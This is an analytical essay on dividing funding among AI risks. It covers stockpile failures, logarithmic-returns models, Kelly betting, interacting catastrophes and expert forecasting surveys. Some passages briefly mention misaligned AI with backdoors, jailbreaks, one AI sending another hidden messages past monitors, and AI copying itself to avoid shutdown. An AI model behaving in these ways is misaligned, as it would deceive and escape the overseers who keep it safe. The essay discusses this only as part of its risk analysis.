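Kuiken and Gottron describe HHS's focus on anthrax and smallpox as preparation for attacks with a low probability and very serious consequences. HHS's choice wasn't based on thinking these threats more likely than a pandemic. Such spending can be sensible even if no attack ever comes, just as fire insurance isn't wasted if the house never burns down. Influenza was also one of the main threats in HHS's plans, and a flu pandemic too would have created a huge demand for masks.

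Officials gave priority to supplies that nobody else would provide, such as smallpox vaccine, which hardly anyone except a government will buy. Masks got lower priority because hospitals buy them every day. This was the weaker part of the officials' reasoning. Relying on the market for masks works when one city has an emergency and can order from elsewhere, but in a pandemic every hospital and every country orders at once.

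Officials could have known beforehand that masks would run short in a pandemic. Federal reviews of the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had stressed the need for domestic factories that could make enough protective equipment. In August 2019, HHS simulated a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Participants found that factories worldwide couldn't meet American demand and that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, too late to act on them. So the main mistake was probably misjudging how a pandemic would affect the supply of masks, rather than how likely one was.

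Commercial influence could also explain the purchases. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some biotech companies' financial interests had largely driven the stockpile's budget decisions. Over a decade, roughly half of that budget had gone on anthrax vaccines from Emergent BioSolutions, while masks and other pandemic supplies repeatedly lost out. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* summarises the findings, which drew on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people.

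If the newspaper was right, HHS's spending is a poor guide to what its experts believed about the risks, and too much worry about anthrax doesn't fully explain the shortage. HHS might have bought less vaccine if it had followed its experts' assessments. But worry and commercial interest could both have contributed. Fear of another anthrax attack helped create a government market for the vaccine, and a company that depended on that market then had a reason to defend it.

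Hindsight also affects which cases people remember. They remember these two because disaster followed, while a government that prepared mainly for one threat and then faced that threat, or faced none, would attract much less criticism. Two failures therefore can't show how often concentrating on one threat goes badly.

### Preparing for all hazards

A common answer to both failures is *all-hazards preparedness*, which means building capabilities that are useful in many kinds of emergency. American emergency planners used this approach long before 2001, and two presidential directives required DHS to adopt it in 2003. DHS began with the 15 emergencies and listed more than 1,600 tasks that a response might involve. It then identified about 300 as critical, such as giving immunisations and informing the public, and grouped these into the 36 capabilities. The method lets planners prepare without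 knowing which disaster will come, though they still have to choose which emergencies to start from.

The stockpile's distribution system was more adaptable than its contents. In March 2020, staff distributed supplies using a plan designed for influenza, and the warehouses and transport worked for the new coronavirus too. But the stockpiled smallpox vaccine does nothing against a coronavirus. Even the plans for influenza, a similar disease, failed where the two diseases differed. They left out diagnostic tests because planners expected to identify patients by their symptoms, but people without symptoms could spread the coronavirus.

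Preventive measures are the least likely to transfer from one threat to another. Intelligence can help police stop a terrorist attack if it arrives in time, but it cannot stop a hurricane. If planners funded only measures that work against several threats, they would neglect intelligence work and smallpox vaccine, although either might be the best protection against a particular catastrophe. Funding only the remedies that AI risks share could likewise neglect the best protection against a particular AI risk.

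Some new technologies might reduce this problem. HHS is investing in vaccine production methods that manufacturers could quickly adapt to different diseases, including the mRNA method behind some COVID-19 vaccines. Kuiken and Gottron say these methods could reduce the need to store so many separate vaccines, but that the stockpile will still need those vaccines until the methods prove successful.

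Calling a program "all-hazards" also doesn't ensure that its spending covers a wide range of threats. The stockpile's official purpose had included other health emergencies since 2002. Yet the last purchasing plan that HHS sent Congress before the pandemic, for 2017 and 2018, did not specifically include contracts for protective equipment.

### Why budgets can stay fixed when opinions change

The officials in these two cases had to divide a budget, unlike the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and their choices limited what later officials could do. Every product added to the stockpile needs storage, and most need replacing when they expire. In December 2019, HHS expected to spend $1.04 billion on anthrax and smallpox in 2022. That was more than the $845 million Congress eventually gave the stockpile for all threats in 2022, although BioShield could pay part of the $1.04 billion.

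People can quickly start worrying about a risk again, but an agency may need years to change its laws, contracts and stocks. Polls showing that people still care about AI's present harms are therefore weak evidence that governments or foundations will keep paying to reduce them. Officials in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise could have told a pollster that they were worried about masks, and the stockpile would still have been short of them in March 2020.

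## How much does it cost to overweight one risk?

Auditors could show that buying anthrax vaccine left less money for masks, but not how much protection the country lost as a result. For AI risks, the loss is even harder to measure. A simple model can still show how quickly the loss grows as a planner devotes too many resources to one risk, and which assumptions that result depends on.

### Dividing a fixed budget

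Suppose a planner divides a fixed budget among several risks and spends *x*ᵢ on risk *i*. Spending has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further dollar on a risk achieves less than the one before. A logarithm is a convenient way to represent this:

Benefit = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all the risks. Each doubling of spending on a given risk brings the same benefit, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $50 million to $100 million. The weight *w*ᵢ measures the size of that benefit, and combines the size of the risk with its tractability (how far work can reduce it). The units of benefit are arbitrary, so the planner can scale the weights to add up to 1.

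An extra dollar on risk *i* adds a benefit of about *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. If this ratio is higher for one risk than for another, the planner can gain by moving a dollar from the second to the first. The best split makes the ratio the same for every risk, so each risk's share of the budget equals its weight. A risk with a weight of 0.3 should get 30% of the money.

Now suppose the planner has the wrong weights, *v*ᵢ, and divides the money by those. Subtracting the benefit of this division from the benefit of the best one leaves:

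Loss = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*w*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ)

The size of the budget cancels out, so the loss depends only on the shares. Cutting every *x*ᵢ to 90% of its value lowers the benefit by the same amount however the planner has divided the budget. A loss of *L* therefore lowers the benefit as much as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−*L*) of a well-divided budget.

Information theorists call this loss formula the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It also appears in the theory of gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who keeps reinvesting his winnings. When the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler's money grows fastest if he bets on each outcome in proportion to its probability, whatever the odds. *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026), a set of Georgia Tech lecture notes, gives a short proof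 for a horse race. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, splits the gambler's growth rate into parts he can't control and one he can, the relative entropy between the horses' true chances and his bets.

The gambler uses a logarithm because wealth multiplies from one race to the next, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Spending on AI risks doesn't compound like that, so to justify using a logarithm, the planner needs evidence that returns diminish logarithmically.

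### An invented example

Suppose misalignment deserves 50% of a budget, misuse 30% and power concentration 20%. These figures are invented for illustration.

A planner who overrates misalignment and divides the money 80/15/5 wastes 22% of it, because someone with the right weights could achieve the same benefit with 78% of the budget. A planner who overrates misalignment less and chooses 60/25/15 wastes only about 2%.

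An equal split wastes about 7% of the budget, so in this case a planner who knows nothing about the weights does much better than one who is confidently wrong. But the waste is this small only because the invented weights are fairly even. If the true weights were 90/5/5, an equal split would waste about half the budget.

Most of the loss in the 80/15/5 split comes from underfunding the smaller risks. Misuse gets half the money it should, and power concentration gets a quarter. The extra money for misalignment makes up for slightly less than half of that loss, because misalignment was already well funded.

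The next table shows how the waste grows as a planner overweights a risk that deserves half the budget, assuming the planner divides the remaining money correctly among the other risks.

| Share given to a risk that deserves 50% | Budget wasted |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 80% |

Raising misalignment's share of the budget from 50% to 60% wastes almost nothing, while raising it from 80% to 90% wastes a further fifth of the budget. Near the best division, doubling the error in the split roughly quadruples the loss. So it matters little whether misalignment gets 50% or 60%, but it matters a great deal whether the other risks together get 20% or 5%.

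The table also shows that nearly all the waste in the 80/15/5 split comes from giving misalignment 80%. If the planner had kept that share and divided the rest correctly, as 12/8, the waste would have fallen only from 22% to 20%.

### Reasons to expect logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives two reasons why research might have logarithmic returns.

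People often have very little idea how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that researchers solve completely once spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. For nuclear fusion, or for writing down a precise description of human values, nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. He suggests, as a rough test, that a problem belongs in this category if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

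Someone who has little idea how much a solution will cost can treat each tenfold range of costs, within limits, as about equally likely. Suppose the cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion. That span contains four tenfold ranges, each with a 25% chance of containing the true cost. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million then adds as much to the chance of success as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion, and each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points.

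The other reason applies to a whole field of many problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. There are then about as many problems that cost around $10 million to solve as around $1 million. Solving all the harder ones costs ten times as much but does about the same amount of good.

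He finds that this holds approximately whether researchers start with the easiest problems or with those that offer the most benefit for their cost. Returns fall a little more slowly if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, a dollar would achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units of spending as after 200. It achieves about a quarter as much when researchers work on every problem at once.

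There is also some historical evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt adds that drug companies may have other problems besides running out of easy discoveries.

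None of this evidence concerns AI safety, and the theory applies better to research than to other kinds of work. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for example, is repetitive and has a roughly known cost. The second thousand orders cost about as much to screen as the first thousand and may be just as likely to include a dangerous one.

### When the first dollars achieve little

The logarithm is least reliable at low spending, where it also matters most. The formula implies that spending nothing on a risk is infinitely bad. This is unrealistic because laws and institutions not designed for AI already give some protection against most AI risks.

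A new field may also need a lot of money before it achieves anything. *A cause can be too neglected* describes this problem in animal welfare, where almost nobody works on issues such as the treatment of rodents fed to pet snakes. Newcomers have to build knowledge from scratch, and new organisations have to hire beginners. Work on AI-enabled power concentration may be at a similar stage.

Politics is a clearer exception. A campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it wins over a majority and the law passes. If two such campaigns each need $10 million and a funder has only $10 million, dividing the money equally would make both fail. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticises researchers in effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) for assuming diminishing returns, an assumption he thinks may lead them to undervalue changes to large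 institutions.

Donny Feng makes a similar argument about plant-based and cultivated meat. He describes the returns as S-shaped, meaning they start slowly, accelerate, and then level off. The field has attracted venture capital and over $2 billion in public funding, so it no longer looks neglected. But funders who left for that reason might do so just before their money began to achieve the most.

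Even in ordinary research, returns in a young field may diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. If output grows with the square root of resources, quadrupling the resources doubles the output. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors measures progress well, but the difference between the two curves changes which budgets look wasteful.

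At the other extreme, if returns didn't diminish at all, every dollar spent on a risk would do as much good as the last, and the best plan would be to put everything into the risk with the highest weight. In Kelly's gambling equivalent, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

The next table compares five ways to split the budget, using the same invented weights of 50/30/20 for misalignment, misuse and power concentration. Each figure is the share of the budget that the split wastes.

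| Division of the budget | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 0% | 3% | 24% |
| 60/25/15 | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| 80/15/5 | 22% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal | 7% | 12% | 33% |
| 100/0/0 | 100% | 34% | 0% |

With constant returns, a planner only has to identify the top risk. If one planner gives misalignment a weight of 80% and another gives it 40%, with 30% for each of the other two risks, both would spend everything on misalignment, and both would be right. But if a planner mistook misuse for the top risk and spent everything on it, 40% of the budget would be wasted.

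The square-root column gives the least support to the complaint that misalignment gets too much of the budget. The best division in that column is about two-thirds for misalignment, a quarter for misuse and a tenth for power concentration, so 80/15/5 is only slightly too lopsided and wastes less than an equal split. People who agree on every weight can therefore still disagree about whether a budget is badly unbalanced if they expect returns to diminish at different rates. Nobody has measured that rate for AI risks, and it could differ between an established field such as alignment and a new one.

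### Where the next dollar should go

Few funders control the whole budget. Most add to what others have already spent, so they need to know where the next dollar would do the most good.

This example again assumes logarithmic returns and the invented weights of 50/30/20. Other funders have already spent $80 million on misalignment, $15 million on misuse and $5 million on power concentration, and a new funder has $10 million to spend. The benefit of an extra dollar is *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, which is 0.5/80 for misalignment, 0.3/15 for misuse and 0.2/5 for power concentration. The new funder's first dollar therefore does more than six times as much good on power concentration, the smallest risk, as on misalignment, the largest.

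The funder should keep giving to power concentration until total spending on that risk reaches $10 million. At that point an extra dollar would do as much good on misuse, so the funder should divide the rest between the two. Power concentration gets $7 million, misuse gets $3 million and misalignment gets nothing. Misalignment would get nothing even from a much larger grant, because the other two risks should receive the first $60 million of new money.

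So a funder who gives nothing to misalignment may still believe that it is the largest risk. A single funder can also be right to specialise completely. In this example, someone with $5 million or less should give all of it to power concentration, because a donation that small hardly changes the returns, and power concentration remains the best option for every dollar.

The complaint that a person or foundation cares about only one risk is weak on its own, because only the field as a whole needs to be balanced. Specialists can create that balance together if other people cover the remaining risks, and each specialist gains from knowing one subject well. A large funder has less reason to specialise, because its own money pushes down the returns. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has said it doesn't want to focus on a single area because its giving there would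 have rapidly diminishing returns.

Mistaken weights waste a larger share of a new funder's grant than of the field's whole budget. Suppose the new funder believes the right weights are 80/15/5. The existing spending then looks balanced, so the funder divides the $10 million in the same proportions. This loses about 59% of the grant's potential benefit, while the same error wastes 22% of the whole budget. The new grant loses more because the best opportunities are the ones earlier funders missed.

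### Neglectedness

A risk is *neglected* if it has received few resources, and many funders treat this as a reason to give. Cotton-Barratt shows how this reasoning follows from logarithmic returns. If a solution would bring a benefit *B* and people have already spent *z* on the problem, an extra dollar is worth about *kB*/*z*, where *k* measures tractability. 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell use a similar but informal method, comparing problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness.

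In this formula, neglectedness often matters more than tractability. Past spending on two problems can easily differ a hundredfold, which changes the value of an extra dollar by the same factor. Tractability varies only with the logarithm of how much more spending a solution might need. Someone who thinks a solution might take up to 10,000 times what people have already spent should therefore value an extra dollar about half as much as someone who thinks it might take up to 100 times. This reasoning assumes that the problem is solvable and that the solution might come soon, so it gives no reason to fund a neglected but impossible project such as a perpetual motion machine.

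Neglectedness therefore works as a shortcut when returns diminish. It can lead to the wrong priorities when a field needs a minimum amount of resources to get started, or when a campaign is close to a majority.

A funder also has to predict how other funders will react. Cotton-Barratt's simplest calculation assumes that they won't, but he acknowledges that they could give less or more in response. If a new $7 million grant for work on power concentration leads another foundation to move $5 million elsewhere, the field gains only $2 million. But if the grant shows that useful work is possible, other funders may contribute too.

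Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether an extra unit of AI safety work should prepare for advanced AI arriving within two decades or in the five decades after that. The median estimate among colleagues at his institute was that early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they thought that work for the early case could be 1.5 times as well targeted, and that the late case would eventually receive ten times as many resources because people would have longer to work on it. Multiplying the three figures made extra work on the early case about three times as valuable, even though that case was less likely.

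Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now would attract more work in future. This reversed the result, making preparing for late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for early arrival. The estimates were also only guesses by a handful of people, whose figures for the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so both deserved attention. His calculation shows that a funder can reasonably prefer to work on the less likely danger, and that how other people respond can matter as much as the probabilities.

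### When the same work reduces several risks

All these calculations assume that money spent on misalignment does nothing to reduce power concentration, but some work, such as alignment audits, helps with both.

Suppose each dollar spent on misalignment also reduces the risk of power concentration by a quarter as much as a dollar spent directly on power concentration. With the same invented weights and logarithmic returns, the best division changes from 50/30/20 to about 67% for misalignment, 30% for misuse and 3% for power concentration. The 80/15/5 split then wastes 7% of the budget instead of 22%, and nearly all of the remaining waste comes from giving misuse too little. Most of the protection against power concentration would come from the misalignment budget, so a 3% share would not mean that funders were neglecting it.

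The quarter, like the weights, is an invented figure, and much alignment research may do nothing to stop a person who controls an obedient system from using it to do harm. But the calculation shows why even accurate counts of the money or staff devoted to each risk aren't enough to tell whether the division is wasteful.

### When the remedies are expensive

The cost of averting one risk can also affect whether another is worth averting. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when protection takes a large part of a society's income, the society can't decide which catastrophes to avert by judging each one separately. Even if averting each of five catastrophes would be worth the cost on its own, it may be best to avert only three.

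Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which would halve consumption (the goods and services people use) at a known future date. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one while the other still threatened, and up to 60%, not 80%, to avert both. Suppose that averting each one costs 35%. Either is worth averting alone, but once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only about 33% of the remaining consumption. The best choice is to avert one and accept the other, even though they are identical.

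This happens for two reasons. Paying for the first protection leaves people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. The first protection also makes the future richer on average, so a loss from the other catastrophe would reduce people's welfare less.

The general rule depends on *risk aversion*, written η, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. For each catastrophe, Martin and Pindyck start with the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to avert it, and the share that averting it would actually cost. They convert each share *s* into a measure of welfare, (1 − *s*)^(1−η) − 1. Call the result *B* for the benefit and *K* for the cost. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score:

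Score = (1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule by saying that benefits add but costs multiply. In one of their examples, averting catastrophe A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting either B or C has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. With η at 2, society would pay half its consumption to avert A, which would cost a third of consumption. It would pay three-eighths to avert either B or C, each of which would cost a fifth.

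| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| A | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| A and B | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 | 1.37 |
| B and C | 2.2 ÷ 1.563 | 1.41 |

A planner who could avert only one should choose A. But a planner who starts with A and then adds whatever helps most will choose A and B, missing the better pair, B and C. The only sure method is to compare every combination. The mistake is equivalent to losing about 2% of the consumption society would have with no protection, every year, forever. That would be a huge sum for a real economy, though it is small next to the loss from averting nothing.

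Many small threats can also reduce how much it makes sense to spend on averting a large one. Suppose η is 4 and there are many minor catastrophes, each worth 1% of consumption to avert at a cost of 0.5%. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, a large catastrophe worth 10% of consumption is then worth averting only if doing so costs less than about 6%. Without the small ones, it would be worth averting at any cost under 10%. This is a reasonable argument for prioritizing several lesser harms over a greater one, but it depends on the lesser harms costing less to prevent relative to the benefit.

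The best choice can also change with risk aversion (η). Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven threats, using figures they call rough. With η at 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. This is because a climate catastrophe is rare but very destructive in their figures, and a more risk-averse society cares more about the worst outcomes. People who agree on every probability could therefore still rank a rare disaster and a frequent harm differently.

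This interdependence matters little for most decisions about AI safety grants. It is strong only when the projects are together large relative to the economy, and it disappears if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. Even a billion-dollar foundation controls a tiny fraction of the world's consumption. A long international halt to AI development might be different, because it could mean giving up much future economic growth. Governments would then have to consider how much they could still spend on pandemics or climate change.

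Extinction doesn't fit Martin and Pindyck's model, because consumption would fall to zero and the loss would be infinite at the levels of risk aversion they use. Simple arithmetic suggests that extinction risks interact in the opposite way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and an engineered pathogen has an independent 10% chance. The chance of surviving both is 72%. Removing the pathogen risk raises it to 80%, a gain of 8 percentage points. If someone else had already removed the AI risk, removing the pathogen risk would raise it from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points. Success against one extinction risk therefore makes work on the other more valuable, because the people that work saves are less likely to die from the first risk.

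## Do planners need an accurate model of AI risks, and do they have one?

Nobody knows the right weights for dividing a budget among AI risks, so planners have to estimate them from risk models that may be wrong. That seems to make an accurate model the first thing a planner needs. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Money, skilled staff and political attention are limited.
2. The best way to divide them depends on how large each risk is and how far work can reduce it.
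3. A planner who misjudges either of these will misdirect effort.
4. So planners need an accurate model of the risks.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Saeri and colleagues cite the US government's framework for managing AI risk, under which organisations should rank risks because resources are finite and some risks are worse than others. But the conclusion leaves open how accurate the model has to be, and small errors don't always matter much. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, giving misalignment 60% of a budget when the best share was 50% wasted only about 2% of the budget.

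The strong version of the claim is that planners need precise probabilities, while the weak version is that they need a rough ranking of the risks and some knowledge of whether each remedy would reduce or increase each risk.

Planners don't need to know the absolute size of each risk for most decisions about dividing an AI budget, because only the relative sizes matter. Suppose one funder puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%, but both think misalignment accounts for half the danger and is as easy to reduce as the rest. They should both give misalignment half the budget. Their disagreement matters when they compare spending on AI safety with spending on malaria, or decide how much economic growth to give up for slower AI development.

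The weak version is more plausible, but how much a planner needs to know depends on the remedy.

### Remedies that work under several risk models

Some work is useful whether misuse or misalignment turns out to be the greater danger. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to carry out harmful tasks on their own. An agent given such an instruction then behaves much like one that started the same task without being told.

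Ngo described several technical problems that are similar for misalignment and misuse. Developers can use much the same tools to monitor an AI system's actions for misalignment and users' requests for misuse. A misaligned system might behave well until some situation triggers different behaviour, and a saboteur could deliberately build in the same pattern, known as a *backdoor*. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that cause the sudden change. Users also *jailbreak* models by writing messages that get a model to break its rules, and one AI system might send another a hidden message with the same effect.

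If Ngo is right, a funder who can't tell whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk can pay for this work and lose little by guessing wrong. All-hazards preparedness relies on the same idea. Saeri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to protections built into the model. The same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so filtering its inputs and outputs could reduce all of these risks.

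But Ngo offers analogies and doesn't measure how much of the work overlaps. A monitor that scans users' requests for weapons recipes could miss two agents sending messages to each other. The shared work also mostly doesn't address power concentration. Saeri and colleagues think this risk comes largely from the structure of markets, which a developer's safety team can't change, so they suggest reducing it through competition policy and labour protections.

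### Remedies that make another risk worse

Other remedies help with one risk and do almost nothing for the rest. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, wouldn't stop an official from using obedient AI systems to seize power. If the planner has overestimated the danger from engineered viruses, the screening improves safety less than expected.

A mistake in a risk model can do more damage when a remedy for one risk increases another. If governments allowed only a few developers to build advanced AI, fewer people could misuse it, but those developers and the governments supervising them would gain power over everyone else.

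The next table uses invented figures throughout to compare these kinds of remedy under two risk models. In one model, misuse has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and power concentration has a 6% chance. In the other, the figures are reversed. The table adds the two risks together, which is accurate enough when both are small.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Change in total risk if misuse is larger | Change if power concentration is larger |
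|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI models | Cuts both risks by a tenth | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Screening DNA orders | Cuts misuse by a third | −3 points | −2 points |
| Restricting AI to a few developers | Cuts misuse by a third, raises power concentration by a third | −1 point | +1 point |

A planner with the wrong risk model still gets the full benefit of audits and some of the benefit of screening, but using that model to choose restrictions increases the total risk. An accurate model therefore matters most when remedies conflict, and less when several risk models support the same remedy.

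Even for restrictions, the planner needs precise probabilities only when the risks of misuse and power concentration are close. With the effects in the table, restrictions help whenever misuse is the larger risk. If misuse were ten times as large as power concentration, a planner could underestimate that ratio by a factor of nine and still choose correctly. But the best available estimates put the two risks close together. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 were 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralisation. A planner can't tell from these estimates whether restrictions would do more good than harm, unless the restrictions affect one risk much more strongly than the other.

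Ngo points out that even for a single weapon, the right remedy can depend on who might use it. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make bioweapons has a reason to oppose releasing powerful models openly. But the worst bioweapons have probably come from governments, which will have advanced AI whatever anyone else does. Someone who mainly fears governments might therefore want open models, because other people could use them for defence. A poll asking whether people worry about AI and bioweapons would record the same answer from both.

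To stop AI safety from splitting into rival camps over this, Ngo suggests treating any group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately as one kind of threat, a "misaligned coalition". This works well for problems such as detecting backdoors, but it doesn't settle how many organisations should have advanced AI, since restrictions still make small groups weaker and large ones stronger.

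Planners can sometimes change the remedy when they can't improve the risk model. A government could restrict advanced AI to a few developers and also require them to admit outside auditors and sell access to everyone on the same terms. If those conditions prevented most of the resulting increase in power concentration, planners would no longer need to know which risk was larger. If Nielsen is right that alignment research speeds up the arrival of superintelligence, it may need similar scrutiny.

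### What surveys of specialists have found

Specialists have disagreed about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe since they were first surveyed. In August 2020, an online survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. In three of the scenarios, the main problem was AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The rest were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other".

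The median answers were nearly equal, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, but individual answers varied. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and nearly all respondents gave some scenario 10% or less. If all the scenarios were equally easy to prevent and returns on spending were logarithmic, a planner who gave one of them 70% of a budget when it deserved 10% would waste more than half the money.

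Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked answers at random. "Other" had the highest median, at 20%, but most of the scenarios respondents had in mind had no public description, so funders can do little to prevent them.

The survey came two years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. It also couldn't show how likely a catastrophe was, because respondents had to assume that one had happened.

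Later surveys have asked how likely a catastrophe is, but a probability alone is not a risk model. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts because it asked about human extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her answer is reasonable if the question is whether the risk deserves attention, but van Erven's objection matters more to a funder because the same probability could justify work on rogue agents or on engineered viruses.

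### Why more discussion hasn't produced agreement

The two sides might still disagree because they have never properly listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They read and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

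| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI does severe damage to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

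By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The groups differed over what would follow the arrival of very capable AI, rather than whether it would arrive this century. The sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

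The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Many of the other useful questions mattered to only one side. The worried group would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from lethal new technologies or from seeing an AI system seek power harmfully.

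The project had only 22 participants, some of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, so the medians can't represent all experts. But it is good evidence that time and goodwill alone are unlikely to produce an agreed model. Better measurements may not be enough either. METR (2025) surveyed eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about what would follow if AI began to automate AI research, and reported that considerable disagreement remained about what measurements of that ability would imply.

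### How accurate have the forecasts been?

One way to choose between the two sides is to see whose predictions have come true. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well, so the results give little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

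Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

The same thing seems to be happening in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April. It asked how long the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The best model at the time managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts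 weren't yet wrong, but most of the increase they predicted had happened within three weeks of the survey opening. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Sceptics outside these panels have made the same mistake. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that AI's rapid improvement had already slowed and that general intelligence seemed remote. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, partly on the grounds that there was plenty of time to solve alignment.

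Planners who underestimate how fast AI will progress will prepare too late, but correcting that error doesn't show which risk deserves more money, because faster progress could make misuse, misalignment and power concentration all arrive sooner. A system's high score on a mathematics exam is no evidence of whether it will deceive its developers or help a dictator. The forecasting record is therefore a much better test of a planner's world model, particularly its assumptions about speed, than of the individual risk models.

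### What the newer rankings can support

The 2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues is more useful for setting priorities than a single estimate of extinction risk, because it compares 24 risks on one scale. But the five worst risks scored too close together to separate, all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5.

The experts on the panel largely agreed that the typical harm would be substantial, but differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without historical examples, including misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime. Apart from naming their top three concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so the ranking partly reflects who rated each risk. People who choose to study a risk may well think it unusually large.

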